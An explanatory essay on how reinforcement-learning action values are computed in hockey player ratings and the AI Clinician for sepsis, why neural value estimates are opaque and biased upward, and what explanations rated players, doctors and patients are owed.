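# Neural action-value estimates: can the people who act on them check how the numbers are reached?

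## What is an action value, and who acts on one?

An action value is a number that estimates how well things will go after a particular action in a particular situation, including later effects as well as the immediate result. The concept comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies decisions with delayed effects. In hockey, action values put shots, passes and blocked shots on a single scale, though only a shot can produce a goal directly. Researchers have trained neural networks to estimate action values for professional hockey and soccer, and for the treatment of patients in intensive care. A general manager who signs a player based on such a number cannot see how the network reached it, and neither can the player. Whether either of them could check it depends first on what the number means and where it comes from.

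Defining an action value requires five terms. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. In hockey, it covers where the puck is, the score, the time left and what has just happened. An *action* is what somebody does in that state. A *reward* is a number that the designers attach to the outcomes they care about, such as 1 for a goal and 0 for everything else. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. It can be unwritten, like the habits of professional hockey players. The *discount*, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces rewards more the later they come, unless γ = 1, when late rewards count in full.

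The action value, or Q-value, of action a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁ is the reward straight after the action, r₂ the one after that, and so on. E stands for the average over all the ways events might unfold, given that someone takes a in s and that a stated policy governs every choice afterwards. That last condition is easy to overlook. A shot that leaves a rebound is worth more to a team that reliably collects rebounds, so an action has no value apart from some policy for what comes next.

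### One shot, worked by hand

Take an invented case. A forward shoots, the reward is 1 if his team scores the next goal and 0 if it does not, and there is no discount. The action value of the shot is then simply the probability that his team scores next. Three things can follow:

| What follows the shot | Probability | Value from there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.080 |
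| His team keeps the puck | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.231 |
| His team loses the puck | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.200 |

The products add up to Q = 0.511. Most of that comes from what happens after the shot, which a plain count of goals and shots leaves out, and less than a sixth from the chance that the shot itself goes in.

A shot's action value can be high just because the shooter's team was already in a good position. Analysts therefore look at the *impact*, which is the action value after an event minus the action value at the event before it. If the previous event, say a pass into the attacking zone, had an action value of 0.48, the impact of the shot is 0.511 − 0.48 = +0.031. If the previous value had been 0.55, the same shot would have an impact of −0.039, and the forward would lose credit for taking it. *Cracking the Black Box* (Sun, Davis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a team driving towards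 an empty net. The team has a high action value whoever holds the puck, so the player who scores should not get more credit than he would for another goal.

### Learning an estimate from later estimates

The example took the values 0.55 and 0.40 for granted. Each of them is an action value too, the value of whatever event comes next, and somebody has to estimate it in the same way. The standard way out of the circle is to start with arbitrary guesses and correct each guess by the one that follows it in the data. In the rule known as SARSA, each recorded step from (s, a) to the next state and action (s′, a′), with reward r in between, changes the estimate like this:

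new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one, and the step size α sets the fraction of that gap to close. Suppose the shot's current estimate is 0.50 and α is 0.1. If the team keeps the puck, the estimate rises to 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.505. If the team loses it, the estimate falls to 0.49. A goal ends the sequence, so there is no next value to add, and the reward of 1 lifts the estimate to 0.55. Over many such shots, with ever smaller steps, the estimate settles where the increases and decreases balance, at 0.511, the figure worked out by hand. The update doesn't need the probabilities 0.08, 0.42 and 0.50 as inputs, because each outcome changes the estimate as often as it occurs.

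Rummery and Niranjan devised the rule in 1994 and preferred to call it "Modified Connectionist Q-Learning". According to O'Reilly's *SARSA*, a textbook chapter, Richard Sutton suggested the name now used, SARSA, which stands for the state, action, reward, state and action that one update needs.

Q-learning changes one term. In place of the value of the action that somebody took next, it uses the largest value among the actions open to them:

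new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

with the maximum running over all possible a′. SARSA thus estimates how things go if people carry on as they do in the data, and Q-learning how they would go if everyone chose best from the next step on. Suppose that, after keeping the puck, the team's usual next play has the value 0.55 and its best available play 0.62. Leaving the other two rows of the table alone, the shot is now worth about 0.540. It is the same shot and the number is higher, because the policy behind it is different. The maximum also brings a hazard. When estimates are noisy, the largest one is often large by accident, and Q-learning then passes the error back to earlier steps. Sutton and Barto (2018) cover both rules in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook.

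A table can hold one estimate for each pair of state and action when there are few pairs, but hockey has far too many. The puck's position and speed vary continuously, and no two moments of play share a whole history, so nearly every cell would stay empty. Earlier hockey models divided the rink and the clock into regions. Liu and Schulte (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Ice Hockey for Context-Aware Player Evaluation*, object that this discards information, makes values jump at the borders between regions and gives poor estimates for situations missing from the data. They instead use a *value network*, a neural network that takes the state and action as numbers and outputs action values. Training reduces the square of the same gap that SARSA reduces. Each training step adjusts weights that all situations share, so one recorded shot also changes the estimates for similar shots that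 nobody has taken.

### The hockey network

Liu and Schulte trained their network on data from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season. The company Sportlogiq had used computer vision to extract the data from video. The dataset contains 3,382,129 events from 1,140 games and involves 2,233 players. Ten features describe each event, including the puck's coordinates and velocity, the time remaining, the goal difference, whether a team is short of players after a penalty, and whether the action succeeded. Each action is one of 13 types and is marked with the team that performs it.

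The first hidden layer is an LSTM, a kind of layer that carries information along a sequence. It reaches back to the last change of possession, but no more than ten events. Two ordinary layers follow, and each of the three has 1,000 units. The network outputs three probabilities that add up to 1: that the home team scores the next goal, that the away team does, and that neither scores before the game ends. For the invented shot, with the home team shooting, these might be 0.511, 0.430 and 0.059. The third probability rises as the game nears its end. Training used SARSA without a discount and took more than five million steps.

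Liu and Schulte chose the next goal as the reward, rather than winning the match. If they had estimated the chance of winning, almost nothing a player did would have value when the team led by two goals with a minute to go. They argue that professionals should keep playing well even then, and that the next goal captures what a coach wants from them. It also credits defenders for blocked shots, which lower the other side's chance of scoring next.

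To rate a player, Liu and Schulte add up the impacts of all his actions over the season and call the total the Goal Impact Metric. Taylor Hall of Edmonton ranked first with a total of 96.40. He had 65 points (goals plus assists), while Patrick Kane of Chicago, who ranked twelfth, had 106. Liu and Schulte attribute Hall's rank to his other actions, above all an exceptional number of passes.

Nobody has a list of players' true worth, so Liu and Schulte check this ranking by correlating it with measures that hockey people already accept. The correlation is 0.93 with points over the season, and 0.67 and 0.76 with the size of new contracts in the two following seasons. These are good figures, but they mostly show that the metric agrees with existing opinion. A club would pay for the metric because of the cases where it disagrees, and the evidence on those cases is thinner. Of 258 players who signed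 new contracts for 2016–17, 32 had a high score and a low salary; a season later, 8 of 125 did. Liu and Schulte suggest that clubs needed an extra year to notice the value that the metric had already shown. They may be right, but different players sign in different years, so the drop could come from who was up for renewal.

Managers would act on these numbers when deciding whom to draft, sign or trade. Liu and Schulte also propose the metric as an "objective basis for contract negotiations", which would involve players and their agents. Sun and colleagues add coaches and athletes, who want to know what to change on the ice as well as whom to hire. Liu and Schulte acknowledge that a player gets credit only for his own recorded actions, so a winger who draws two defenders out of position without touching the puck gets no credit. *Data-Driven Action-Value Functions for Evaluating Players in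 Professional Team Sports* (Liu, 2020) extended the approach to soccer.

### The AI Clinician

The hockey network only describes what players do, but the AI Clinician recommends treatment for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built the system and described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Doctors in intensive care treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and they differ widely over how much of each to give.

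The system keeps its action values in a table. Komorowski and colleagues took the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston, divided each into four-hour blocks and described every block by 48 variables, such as vital signs, laboratory results and age. A clustering algorithm then sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, and each group counts as one state. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) explain in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* that a new patient is assigned to the group whose average values are closest to the patient's own. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, and the lowest level of each is "none". The table therefore has 18,750 cells, few enough for a computer to fill easily.

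The reward, given at the end of the record, is +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The discount is 0.99 per block, so a survival reward 18 blocks (three days) ahead counts for about 83. Without the discount, the value of a dose is 100p − 100(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival, so a value of 80 would correspond to a 90 per cent chance.

Komorowski and colleagues filled two tables from these records. The first, computed with a SARSA-type update, holds the value of each dose if doctors carry on as they did. For the second, they counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each dose. They dropped moves that occurred fewer than five times so that the system would recommend only treatments that doctors had used with some regularity. They then applied policy iteration, which starts from a random policy, calculates the values under it, switches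 every state to its highest-valued action, and repeats until nothing changes. Policy iteration and Q-learning both end at the best policy they can find, but only policy iteration needs the probabilities estimated from those counts. The system recommends the dose with the largest value in the patient's row.

A doctor at the bedside would decide whether to follow that recommendation, and the patient would receive the treatment. The version that Nagendran and colleagues showed to doctors displayed two suggested doses, without a range or measure of confidence, and did not display the action values. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet evaluated the model prospectively in a clinical setting. Later that year, Nagendran and colleagues described such an evaluation as under way. Komorowski and colleagues had found the lowest mortality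 among patients whose actual doses matched the system's, but *Precision medicine in sepsis* cautions that this association does not show that following the system helps. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a 2026 review, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still being developed or validated.

Even the reward is open to dispute. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, criticise data labels that treat every death as a failure, because for some frail or very ill patients sepsis marks the natural end of life. A reward of −100 for any death is such a label. If a doctor is weighing comfort against a few more days on a ventilator, the table's numbers leave out that trade-off, even if they are computed accurately.

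Raghu and colleagues applied a neural network to the same treatment problem, as described in the 2020 review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*. The network took the patient's measurements directly and estimated values for a five-by-five grid of doses. They used a variant of Q-learning designed to curb the overestimates that come from taking the maximum. Value networks are also used to train language models. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) describes how a learned "critic" can estimate the final reward from a half-written answer.

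### Explaining a number, copying the model, auditing it

The manager, the player, the doctor and the patient are all *stakeholders*, meaning people who act on an estimate, are subject to it or are responsible for its use. They may want different things when they ask to understand an action value.

The forward whose shot had an impact of −0.039 wants to know why the network gave it that number. A useful explanation would name the features of the situation that led to it. For example, it might say that he shot from a bad angle while his team controlled the puck. Such an explanation can correctly describe how the network reached the number even if the network misjudged the shot.

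A club's analyst may want an explanation that covers every shot at once. One option is to change the network's inputs one at a time and plot how the output responds. Another is to train a simpler model, called a *surrogate model* or mimic model, to reproduce the network's outputs. Sun and colleagues built theirs as a decision tree with a small linear formula at the end of each branch. A surrogate's *fidelity* is how closely its outputs match those of the original. Sun and colleagues measure the mismatch as the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the two models' outputs on the test cases. A lower error means higher fidelity.

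High fidelity doesn't show that either model is right. Suppose the network values the shot at 0.511 and the surrogate values it at 0.509, but teams in that position score next 45 per cent of the time. The surrogate is within 0.002 of the network, but both values are about 0.06 too high. Training the surrogate to match the network more closely would move its estimate towards 0.511, further from the actual rate.

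An *audit* is a check, by someone other than the builder, of how an estimate is reached and whether it is right. A test of whether the hockey network's estimates are right is straightforward to set up, since an outsider with the match records can count how often the team did score next. The AI Clinician's recommendations are harder to test, because their values describe what would happen under a policy that the doctors in the records were not following.

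## Why can users not see how a neural network reaches its number?

The usual explanation is the network's complexity, and nobody can follow the arithmetic of the hockey network. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a review of more than 250 papers, Saulières (2026) attributes the opacity of recent AI models notably to deep networks. Even if the arithmetic were easy, users would still not see much of what lies behind an action value. It averages over many possible futures, and training fits it to other estimates. It also depends on a policy and a reward that the user may never have heard of. For unusual actions, the estimate may rest on hardly any data.

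### Many futures in one number

Suppose that two shots both have an action value of 0.5, meaning that the shooter's team has an even chance of scoring the next goal:

| Shot | Goal | Team keeps the puck | Team loses the puck | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close range | 0.20 × 1 | never | 0.80 × 0.375 | 0.200 + 0.300 = 0.5 |
| Long range | never | 0.50 × 0.55 | 0.50 × 0.45 | 0.275 + 0.225 = 0.5 |

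The close-range shot goes in one time in five and otherwise leaves the opponents with the better chance. The long-range shot changes little. A coach whose defenders are exhausted should avoid the close-range shot, because losing the puck will hurt his team more than it would on average. He cannot use the value of 0.5 to distinguish the two shots. He cannot use match records either, because they contain only one outcome for each past shot and none yet for the shot he is considering.

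Discounting also makes the value depend on when the outcome comes. In the AI Clinician, the sepsis system, a value of about 83 could describe a patient who is certain to survive and whose record ends in three days, or one who has a 92 per cent chance of survival and whose record ends with the current four-hour block. A doctor would see these patients as very different. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) says the single number may be "overly restrictive" and suggests using a list of values instead.

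### Estimates fitted to other estimates

An analyst who doubts the 0.5 cannot trace it to a list of goals, because SARSA moves the estimate for a shot towards the network's own estimate for the next event. A goal fifteen events after the shot directly changes only the estimate for the last event before the goal. Later updates carry that change back one event at a time and mix it with the effects of thousands of other sequences.

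Training also overwrites the intermediate numbers that shape an estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes an example, the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from the screen. DQN takes its training targets from an older copy of itself and replaces that copy at regular intervals. Unless somebody saves every copy, those numbers no longer exist when a user asks about the estimate.

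Some value networks learn differently. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines a chess network that learns to predict the results of games it has played against itself. Each training example is based on a real result, but the network combines millions of these results into one set of weights.

### About six million weights

The version of the hockey network that Sun and colleagues used takes in 39 numbers for each event, made up of 12 variables and 27 on-off inputs, one for each type of action. These numbers go first into the long short-term memory (LSTM) layer. At each event, three "gates" with values between 0 and 1 control how much of the layer's running memory to keep, how much new content to add and how much to pass on. A fourth calculation produces the new content. For each of the layer's 1,000 units, each of the four calculations uses a weight for every input, a weight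 for each of the layer's 1,000 previous outputs, and a constant.

| Part of the network | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM layer | 4 × 1,000 × (39 + 1,000 + 1) | 4,160,000 |
| Two further layers | 2 × 1,000 × (1,000 + 1) | 2,002,000 |
| Three outputs | 3 × (1,000 + 1) | 3,003 |

The total is about 6.2 million weights, estimated from the layer sizes, though details of the software could shift it slightly. The ten-event window adds no weights, because the LSTM uses the same ones at every event, but it means each output depends on up to 390 input numbers.

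Users can't see how the network reaches its number even when its weights are public. Someone with the file could print every weight and redo the calculation by hand, which would take more than 40 million multiplications. They would get 0.511 again without learning why, because a single weight means nothing by itself. Each unit in the later layers outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, so different weights matter in different situations. Moving the shooter back by a metre may lower the value in one situation and leave it unchanged in another. Sun and colleagues point out that a person who wants to know what would happen if one input changed has to run the whole network again.

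Even when only three units are active in one of a network's layers, it can be hard to say which one does what. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on such a network, which plays the video game Pong at expert level. In a straight-line fit, no single unit explains more than 27 per cent of the variation in the estimated value, while a small neural network that combines all three explains 99.3 per cent. One unit is nearly useless for choosing a move, yet the score falls from 19.4 to 7.4 without it, and the paper concludes that this unit encodes value. That may be right, but a second unit has almost the same correlation with value (0.513 against 0.516).

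### What researchers find inside value networks

Researchers can measure what information the layers of a value network contain. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) did this in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* for systems that learn to play video games. Each system has an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, a value network that estimates the total reward still to come under the actor's current policy. The critic values states rather than actions. The actor and critic often share their early layers. Garcin and colleagues trained some systems with shared layers and others with separate ones on Procgen, a collection of 16 games with many levels each, and then compared what information the layers contained.

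Their measure was mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are unrelated. For PPO, a widely used training algorithm, separating the layers changed the information in them as follows, compared with shared layers:

| Information about | Actor's layers | Critic's layers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
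| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| Which action came between two successive moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are successive | −96% | +324% |

So the critic's layers held more information about the particular level and less about the action. Garcin and colleagues explain why with an invented example of an assembly line, where a worker accepts or rejects parts. The worker only has to know whether the current part is defective to choose correctly, but estimating the reward still to come requires knowing how many parts are left, which depends on the level. The pattern also appeared with two other training algorithms.

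A value may be high partly because the network has learned to respond to signs of a particular level, which a player would not think of as features of a good position. It would take a separate test to find out whether the hockey network responds in the same way to signs of particular matches.

A layer can also contain information that the network does not use. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies networks that solve puzzles such as sudokus and mazes. Simple linear formulas could recover many facts about a puzzle from the layers, but deleting the parts of the signal that those formulas relied on had only a weak effect, or about the same effect as deleting random parts. The same doubt applies to the measurements by Garcin and colleagues, which show what someone could extract from the critic's layers but not how the critic arrives at its output.

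Naderi and colleagues instead edited the inputs and recorded how the output changed. Their critic came from a system trained on Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and eventually mines a diamond. They took 3,483 moments just before the player collected its first diamond, then removed the diamond, the iron pickaxe needed to mine it, or both. In 95.6 per cent of cases, the critic gave its highest value to the unedited version. If the critic had merely linked diamonds with reward, removing the pickaxe should not have lowered its value.

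More strangely, the same critic gave lower values to both early and late scenes in 89 per cent of 10,000 episodes when the player was given the inventory from a late stage of the game. Crafter rewards each achievement only the first time, so a full inventory is a sign that few of those rewards remain. As a result, the critic typically gave a lower value to a scene with stone when the player had the wooden pickaxe needed to mine it. Somebody reading the values would be unlikely to guess the reason. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit "world model", which seems more than these comparisons can support. The comparisons come from one training run and show how the output changes when the input is edited, but not how the critic calculates it.

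Work on that calculation has gone further in chess. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network Leela Chess Zero into simpler components and traced tactical considerations through them in a detailed case study. They still describe the internal computation of networks that play at this level as largely opaque.

### The policy and the reward behind the number

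A user could misread an action value even with a complete account of the calculation. The hockey network values an action as if play will then continue as it usually does in the National Hockey League. Sun and colleagues' list of input variables includes which side has the puck, but no team or player names. A shot that leaves a rebound therefore gets much the same value whether the shooter's team is good or bad at collecting rebounds. The manager of a team that is bad at collecting them would need to know this before using the number.

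The effect can be large in chess. The network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* learned from its own games, so its values approximate what a position is worth to a player like itself. It was tested on puzzles, each with a solution move. Where the network found the solution, it gave the side to move a 63.0 per cent chance of winning on average. For a group of puzzles where it missed the solution, the average was 21.6 per cent. Yet in 97.0 per cent of the missed puzzles, it gave a higher value to the position after the solution move. The low figure makes sense for a player who probably won't find the move, but not for a grandmaster who has already found it.

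The reward can mislead in the same way. In the Crafter experiment, 69 per cent of episodes ended with the player walking into lava. The system earned 1 for each new achievement and gained or lost 0.1 with each point of health. Lava ended the game without a penalty, while slow starvation brought one for every point of health lost. Regaining a point later didn't fully make up for losing it, because later rewards were discounted. In 72 per cent of cases, the critic's value just before the lava was negative, so by its estimate ending the game immediately was better than carrying on. When Naderi and colleagues trained another system with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour stopped. A user who took the value as a general measure of how well the game was going would have missed this explanation, which depended on knowing the list of rewards.

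### Actions that people rarely take

Professional hockey players seldom shoot from the neutral zone, the middle third of the rink. Sun and colleagues obtained values for such shots by changing the action in recorded events, for example from a pass to a shot, and running the network on the altered events. They expected these values to be low, since skilled players usually have good reasons for what they do. This expectation is reasonable, but there are few recorded shots from the neutral zone to check it against. The network interpolates the values from the data it has, and they look no different from values based on thousands of similar events.

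van Hasselt and colleagues show what can go wrong with a deliberately easy example. They fitted curves to exact, noise-free action values at a limited number of points. A stiff curve missed even some of those points. A more flexible curve passed through all of them but strayed further from the truth in between. Neural networks are very flexible, which helps where there are plenty of data and gives them room to go wrong where there are few.

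A table can leave cells blank where there is too little data. When Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician, their display showed a value only for doses that doctors had given more than five times to patients in that state. Five is a low threshold, but a doctor can see from a blank cell that the dose was rarely or never given. The hockey network always outputs a number, so its users get no such warning.

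### Why the largest estimate is usually too high

Errors do more harm when somebody picks the largest of several estimates. Suppose a player can pass, shoot or carry the puck, and each option has a true value of 0.5. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the three is too high unless all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight.

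The average excess follows in three steps:

1. The difference between two of the errors has standard deviation √2 · σ, so its average size, ignoring the sign, is 2σ/√π.
2. For any three numbers, the three distances between pairs add up to twice the distance from the lowest to the highest. The average distance from lowest to highest is therefore half of 3 × 2σ/√π, or 3σ/√π.
3. By symmetry, the highest estimate is on average half that distance above the true value. The excess is 3σ/(2√π) ≈ 0.846 × 0.05 ≈ 0.042.

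Q-learning would therefore pass 0.542 back to the previous event instead of 0.5. If the estimates there have new errors of the same size, taking the maximum again raises the excess to about 0.085. The excess also grows with the number of options. With 25, the number of doses in the AI Clinician's grid, taking the maximum once gives a value about 0.098 too high.

Thrun and Schwartz first investigated this effect in 1993. They showed, as van Hasselt and colleagues report, that with m actions and errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the overestimate can reach γε(m − 1)/(m + 1). Van Hasselt and colleagues then showed that if all m actions have the same true value and the errors cancel out but have a mean square of C, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For three actions with a typical error of 0.05, that minimum is 0.035. This holds whether the errors come from random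 events, too little data or a poorly fitting network.

Overestimation can change which action ranks highest because, in practice, the excess varies between states and actions. A uniform excess would leave the ranking unchanged. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's estimates in six Atari games with the rewards that its learned policies collected. The estimates were consistently higher by the end of training, sometimes vastly so. In two extreme cases, the system's score dropped when the overestimation began. These games should have been favourable to DQN because they involve no randomness.

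In 2010, van Hasselt proposed a remedy called Double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to supply its value. If the first set happens to rate the shot highest, the second set's estimate for the shot is still 0.5 on average, because its errors are independent. Double DQN, the version for neural networks, uses DQN's older copy of the network as the second set. That copy shares much of its history with the current network, so their errors are not independent. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that Double DQN removes only part of the bias.

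In training, the hockey network avoids the overestimation caused by taking a maximum, because SARSA doesn't take one. A coach reintroduces it if he compares the network's values for a pass, a shot and a carry and trusts the highest one. He can't tell from a value of 0.542 that 0.042 of it is error.

### A table that anyone can read

Replacing the network with a table would not fully solve the problem. The AI Clinician uses a table, and anyone can look up any of its 18,750 cells. Suppose the cell for a certain state and a moderate dose of fluid contains 62. That number comes from the values of the states that patients moved to after that dose, weighted by how often they moved to each. Those values depend in turn on the values of further states. An expert with the transition counts could list the first step, which is not possible with the hockey network. But each state on the list would be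 another group of patients with its own value, and that value would need the same explanation.

Sivaraman and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to explain the system's recommendations to doctors with a chart of the five variables that contributed most to placing a patient in a particular state. The chart showed how the system grouped patients, a step that comes before any dose is considered. It didn't explain why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory value, should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors, as one doctor asked. Another doctor spent effort trying to "guess where the recommendations are coming from". Sivaraman and colleagues also noticed that the table often gave several doses similar values. In such near-ties, estimation error can easily decide which dose ranks highest, and the table doesn't show when this has happened.

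A readable copy of a network can therefore remove only the opacity that comes from the weights. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) presents a surrogate tree that makes each prediction with a single linear formula, which is easier to inspect than six million weights. But like any surrogate, the tree copies the network's errors, such as an overestimate of 0.542, and it gives the same 0.5 to the close-range and the long-range shot.

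The builders can write down the policy and the reward, so users don't need a copy of the network to see them. A tree that copies the network can partly reveal thin data, because it can show how many events lie behind each formula. These counts would warn users about rarely taken actions, provided the builders count real events separately from the ones they made up by swapping actions.

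## What explanation is owed to those who act on the estimates or are judged by them?

The builders of a value network could publish its reward, the policy it assumes, the number of events behind each estimate and even its weights. How much of this they owe someone depends on how that person is involved with the estimate. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, reviewed more than 100 publications and divided the people concerned into five classes. Users act on a system's outputs, and affected parties are the people affected by the resulting decisions. Developers build the system, deployers decide to put it into use, and regulators set the rules. One person can belong to several classes. For example, a coach who buys a rating system for his own team is both a deployer and a user.

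In hockey and intensive care, these people have quite different questions:

| Who | Class | Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | User | What should my players do differently? | The effect of things they control, such as the angle of a shot |
| Rated player | Affected party | Is my rating wrong or unfair? | What counts towards the rating, what it omits, and which events cost him most |
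| General manager | Deployer | Can I rely on this when I sign players? | How earlier signings turned out |
| Doctor | User | Should I give this dose to this patient now? | The reason for the dose, and how often similar patients received it |
| Patient | Affected party | Is this the right treatment for me? | What the system counts as a good outcome, and the alternatives |
| Developer | Developer | Where does the model go wrong, and why? | Cases with large errors, and the inputs behind them |
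| Regulator | Regulator | Is the system safe, and who answers for mistakes? | Test results, and records of who decided what |

An explanation can be correct but useless to the person who gets it. Suppose the network gives a shot a low value, mostly because little time remains and only slightly because of the angle. The coach can't change the time remaining, so he needs to know about the small effect of the angle. A developer who suspects that the network handles the last minutes badly would want to examine the effect of time instead. A patient's family may not care how the AI Clinician, the sepsis system, calculates its values. They may want to know that it counts survival after 90 days as a full success, whatever the patient's condition by then.

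Langer and colleagues also separate people's desire for a system to be fair, for example, from their desire to be able to tell whether it is. Explanations mainly help with the second. A player who learns why his rating is low may discover that it is unfair, but somebody still has to change it.

Most of the publications that Langer and colleagues reviewed simply assert that explanations meet people's needs. For trust, the need that came up most often, the review lists two studies with supporting evidence, three with mixed results and six with inconclusive ones. So the case for a duty to explain has to rest on argument rather than on a proven benefit.

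### Responsibility for following advice

One argument starts from the doctor:

1. A doctor who gives a dose answers for it, even if software suggested it.
2. It is fair to hold her responsible only if she was able to judge the suggestion.
3. She can judge it only if she can see the reasons for it.

If all three premises are true, a hospital that holds her responsible owes her the reasons. Langer and colleagues support the second premise. They point out that someone who acts on an output may have no way of knowing it was wrong, and that blaming only that person would ignore the system's part in the mistake.

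The third premise is weaker. Doctors rely on laboratory tests whose chemistry they couldn't explain, because they know how often the tests are right. A track record can stand in for reasons, but it is an average. If a system recommends the better of two doses for 90 patients in 100, the doctor can expect ten bad recommendations but can't tell whether this patient will get one of them. Reasons help when she has information that the system lacks. If the recommendation depends on a blood pressure reading and she knows that the sensor had slipped, she can discard the recommendation. The argument therefore supports giving her reasons that she can compare with what she sees at the bedside, which a general description of the algorithm wouldn't provide.

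### Being able to contest a rating

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts with the people a system judges. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model to rate its teachers and used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and belonged to a private company, and teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify rating people by a measure it could not explain. A hockey player whose club lets him go because of a low Goal Impact Metric could ask the same question.

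Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To justify such a limit, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that nothing less would protect it as well, and that the burden it imposes is tolerable. The interest is "informed self-advocacy", which is people's ability to influence the rules that govern them, plan their conduct around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. Opaque decisions undermine all three parts of this ability. A player who doesn't know what the metric rewards can't object to the choice of reward, work on the right skills or spot an error.

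Vredenburgh also answers the objection that evidence of a mistake might be enough without an explanation. Her example is Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected for low-skilled jobs after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns only that a score counted against him usually can't tell whether it was sensible to count it, so he also needs the reasons for using it.

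Her argument applies only to hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, either because these exercise unavoidable power over them or because they distribute goods too important to go without. A school system or a welfare office fits easily. A professional hockey league is hierarchical, and a player has few other places to earn a comparable living, but he chose a career that hardly anyone needs to enter. Vredenburgh leaves open how far her requirements extend into the labour market, so the player's claim to an explanation is plausible on her account, but she hasn't established it.

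She says decision-makers should describe the main rules of the calculation, rather than all of it, and explain why those rules are appropriate, with free expert help for people who need it. For example, an Australian government algorithm looked for people who had received too much in benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Anyone who knows that rule can see why people with seasonal work received mistaken debt notices. Similarly, the winger who draws two defenders out of position without touching the puck doesn't need the network's six million weights to contest his rating. He has grounds to do so as soon as he learns that the metric credits only a player's own recorded actions.

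According to Vredenburgh, people need to know what actually causes good outcomes in order to plan ahead. She distinguishes this from knowing how a change in the inputs would alter a model's output. This difference matters to a rated player. Liu and Schulte attributed Taylor Hall's first place largely to his exceptional number of passes. A player who hears this might pass more often to raise his total, even when a shot would serve his team better. The network learned from passes that players chose to make, which may be a poor guide to the value of the extra ones.

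### Catching errors

Inspecting a model can reveal a mistake that its accuracy hides. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk. If doctors had used the prediction as a reason to treat them less urgently, patients could have died. An action value carries the same danger because it also depends on what people in the data did afterwards.

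Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, applies the point to disputes about single decisions. If a hospital used the wrong laboratory value, access to the data is enough to expose the error. But to dispute how the system weighed correct data, the patient has to know what led to the recommendation. Buijsman adds that developers could repair a system more precisely if they knew why it had failed. He admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, since even a developer who understands a fault often can do little but retrain the network on different data.

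### The case for testing instead

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. Doctors accept such drugs because trials show that they help patients. Buijsman reports that critics of mandatory explanation draw a similar conclusion about AI. They argue that where the underlying causes are poorly understood, requiring explanations can harm patients by ruling out the more accurate system. If an opaque test misses 5 of every 100 cases and a readable one misses 8, choosing the readable test leaves three more people undiagnosed. Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that thorough validation protects patients better than the explanations available at the time.

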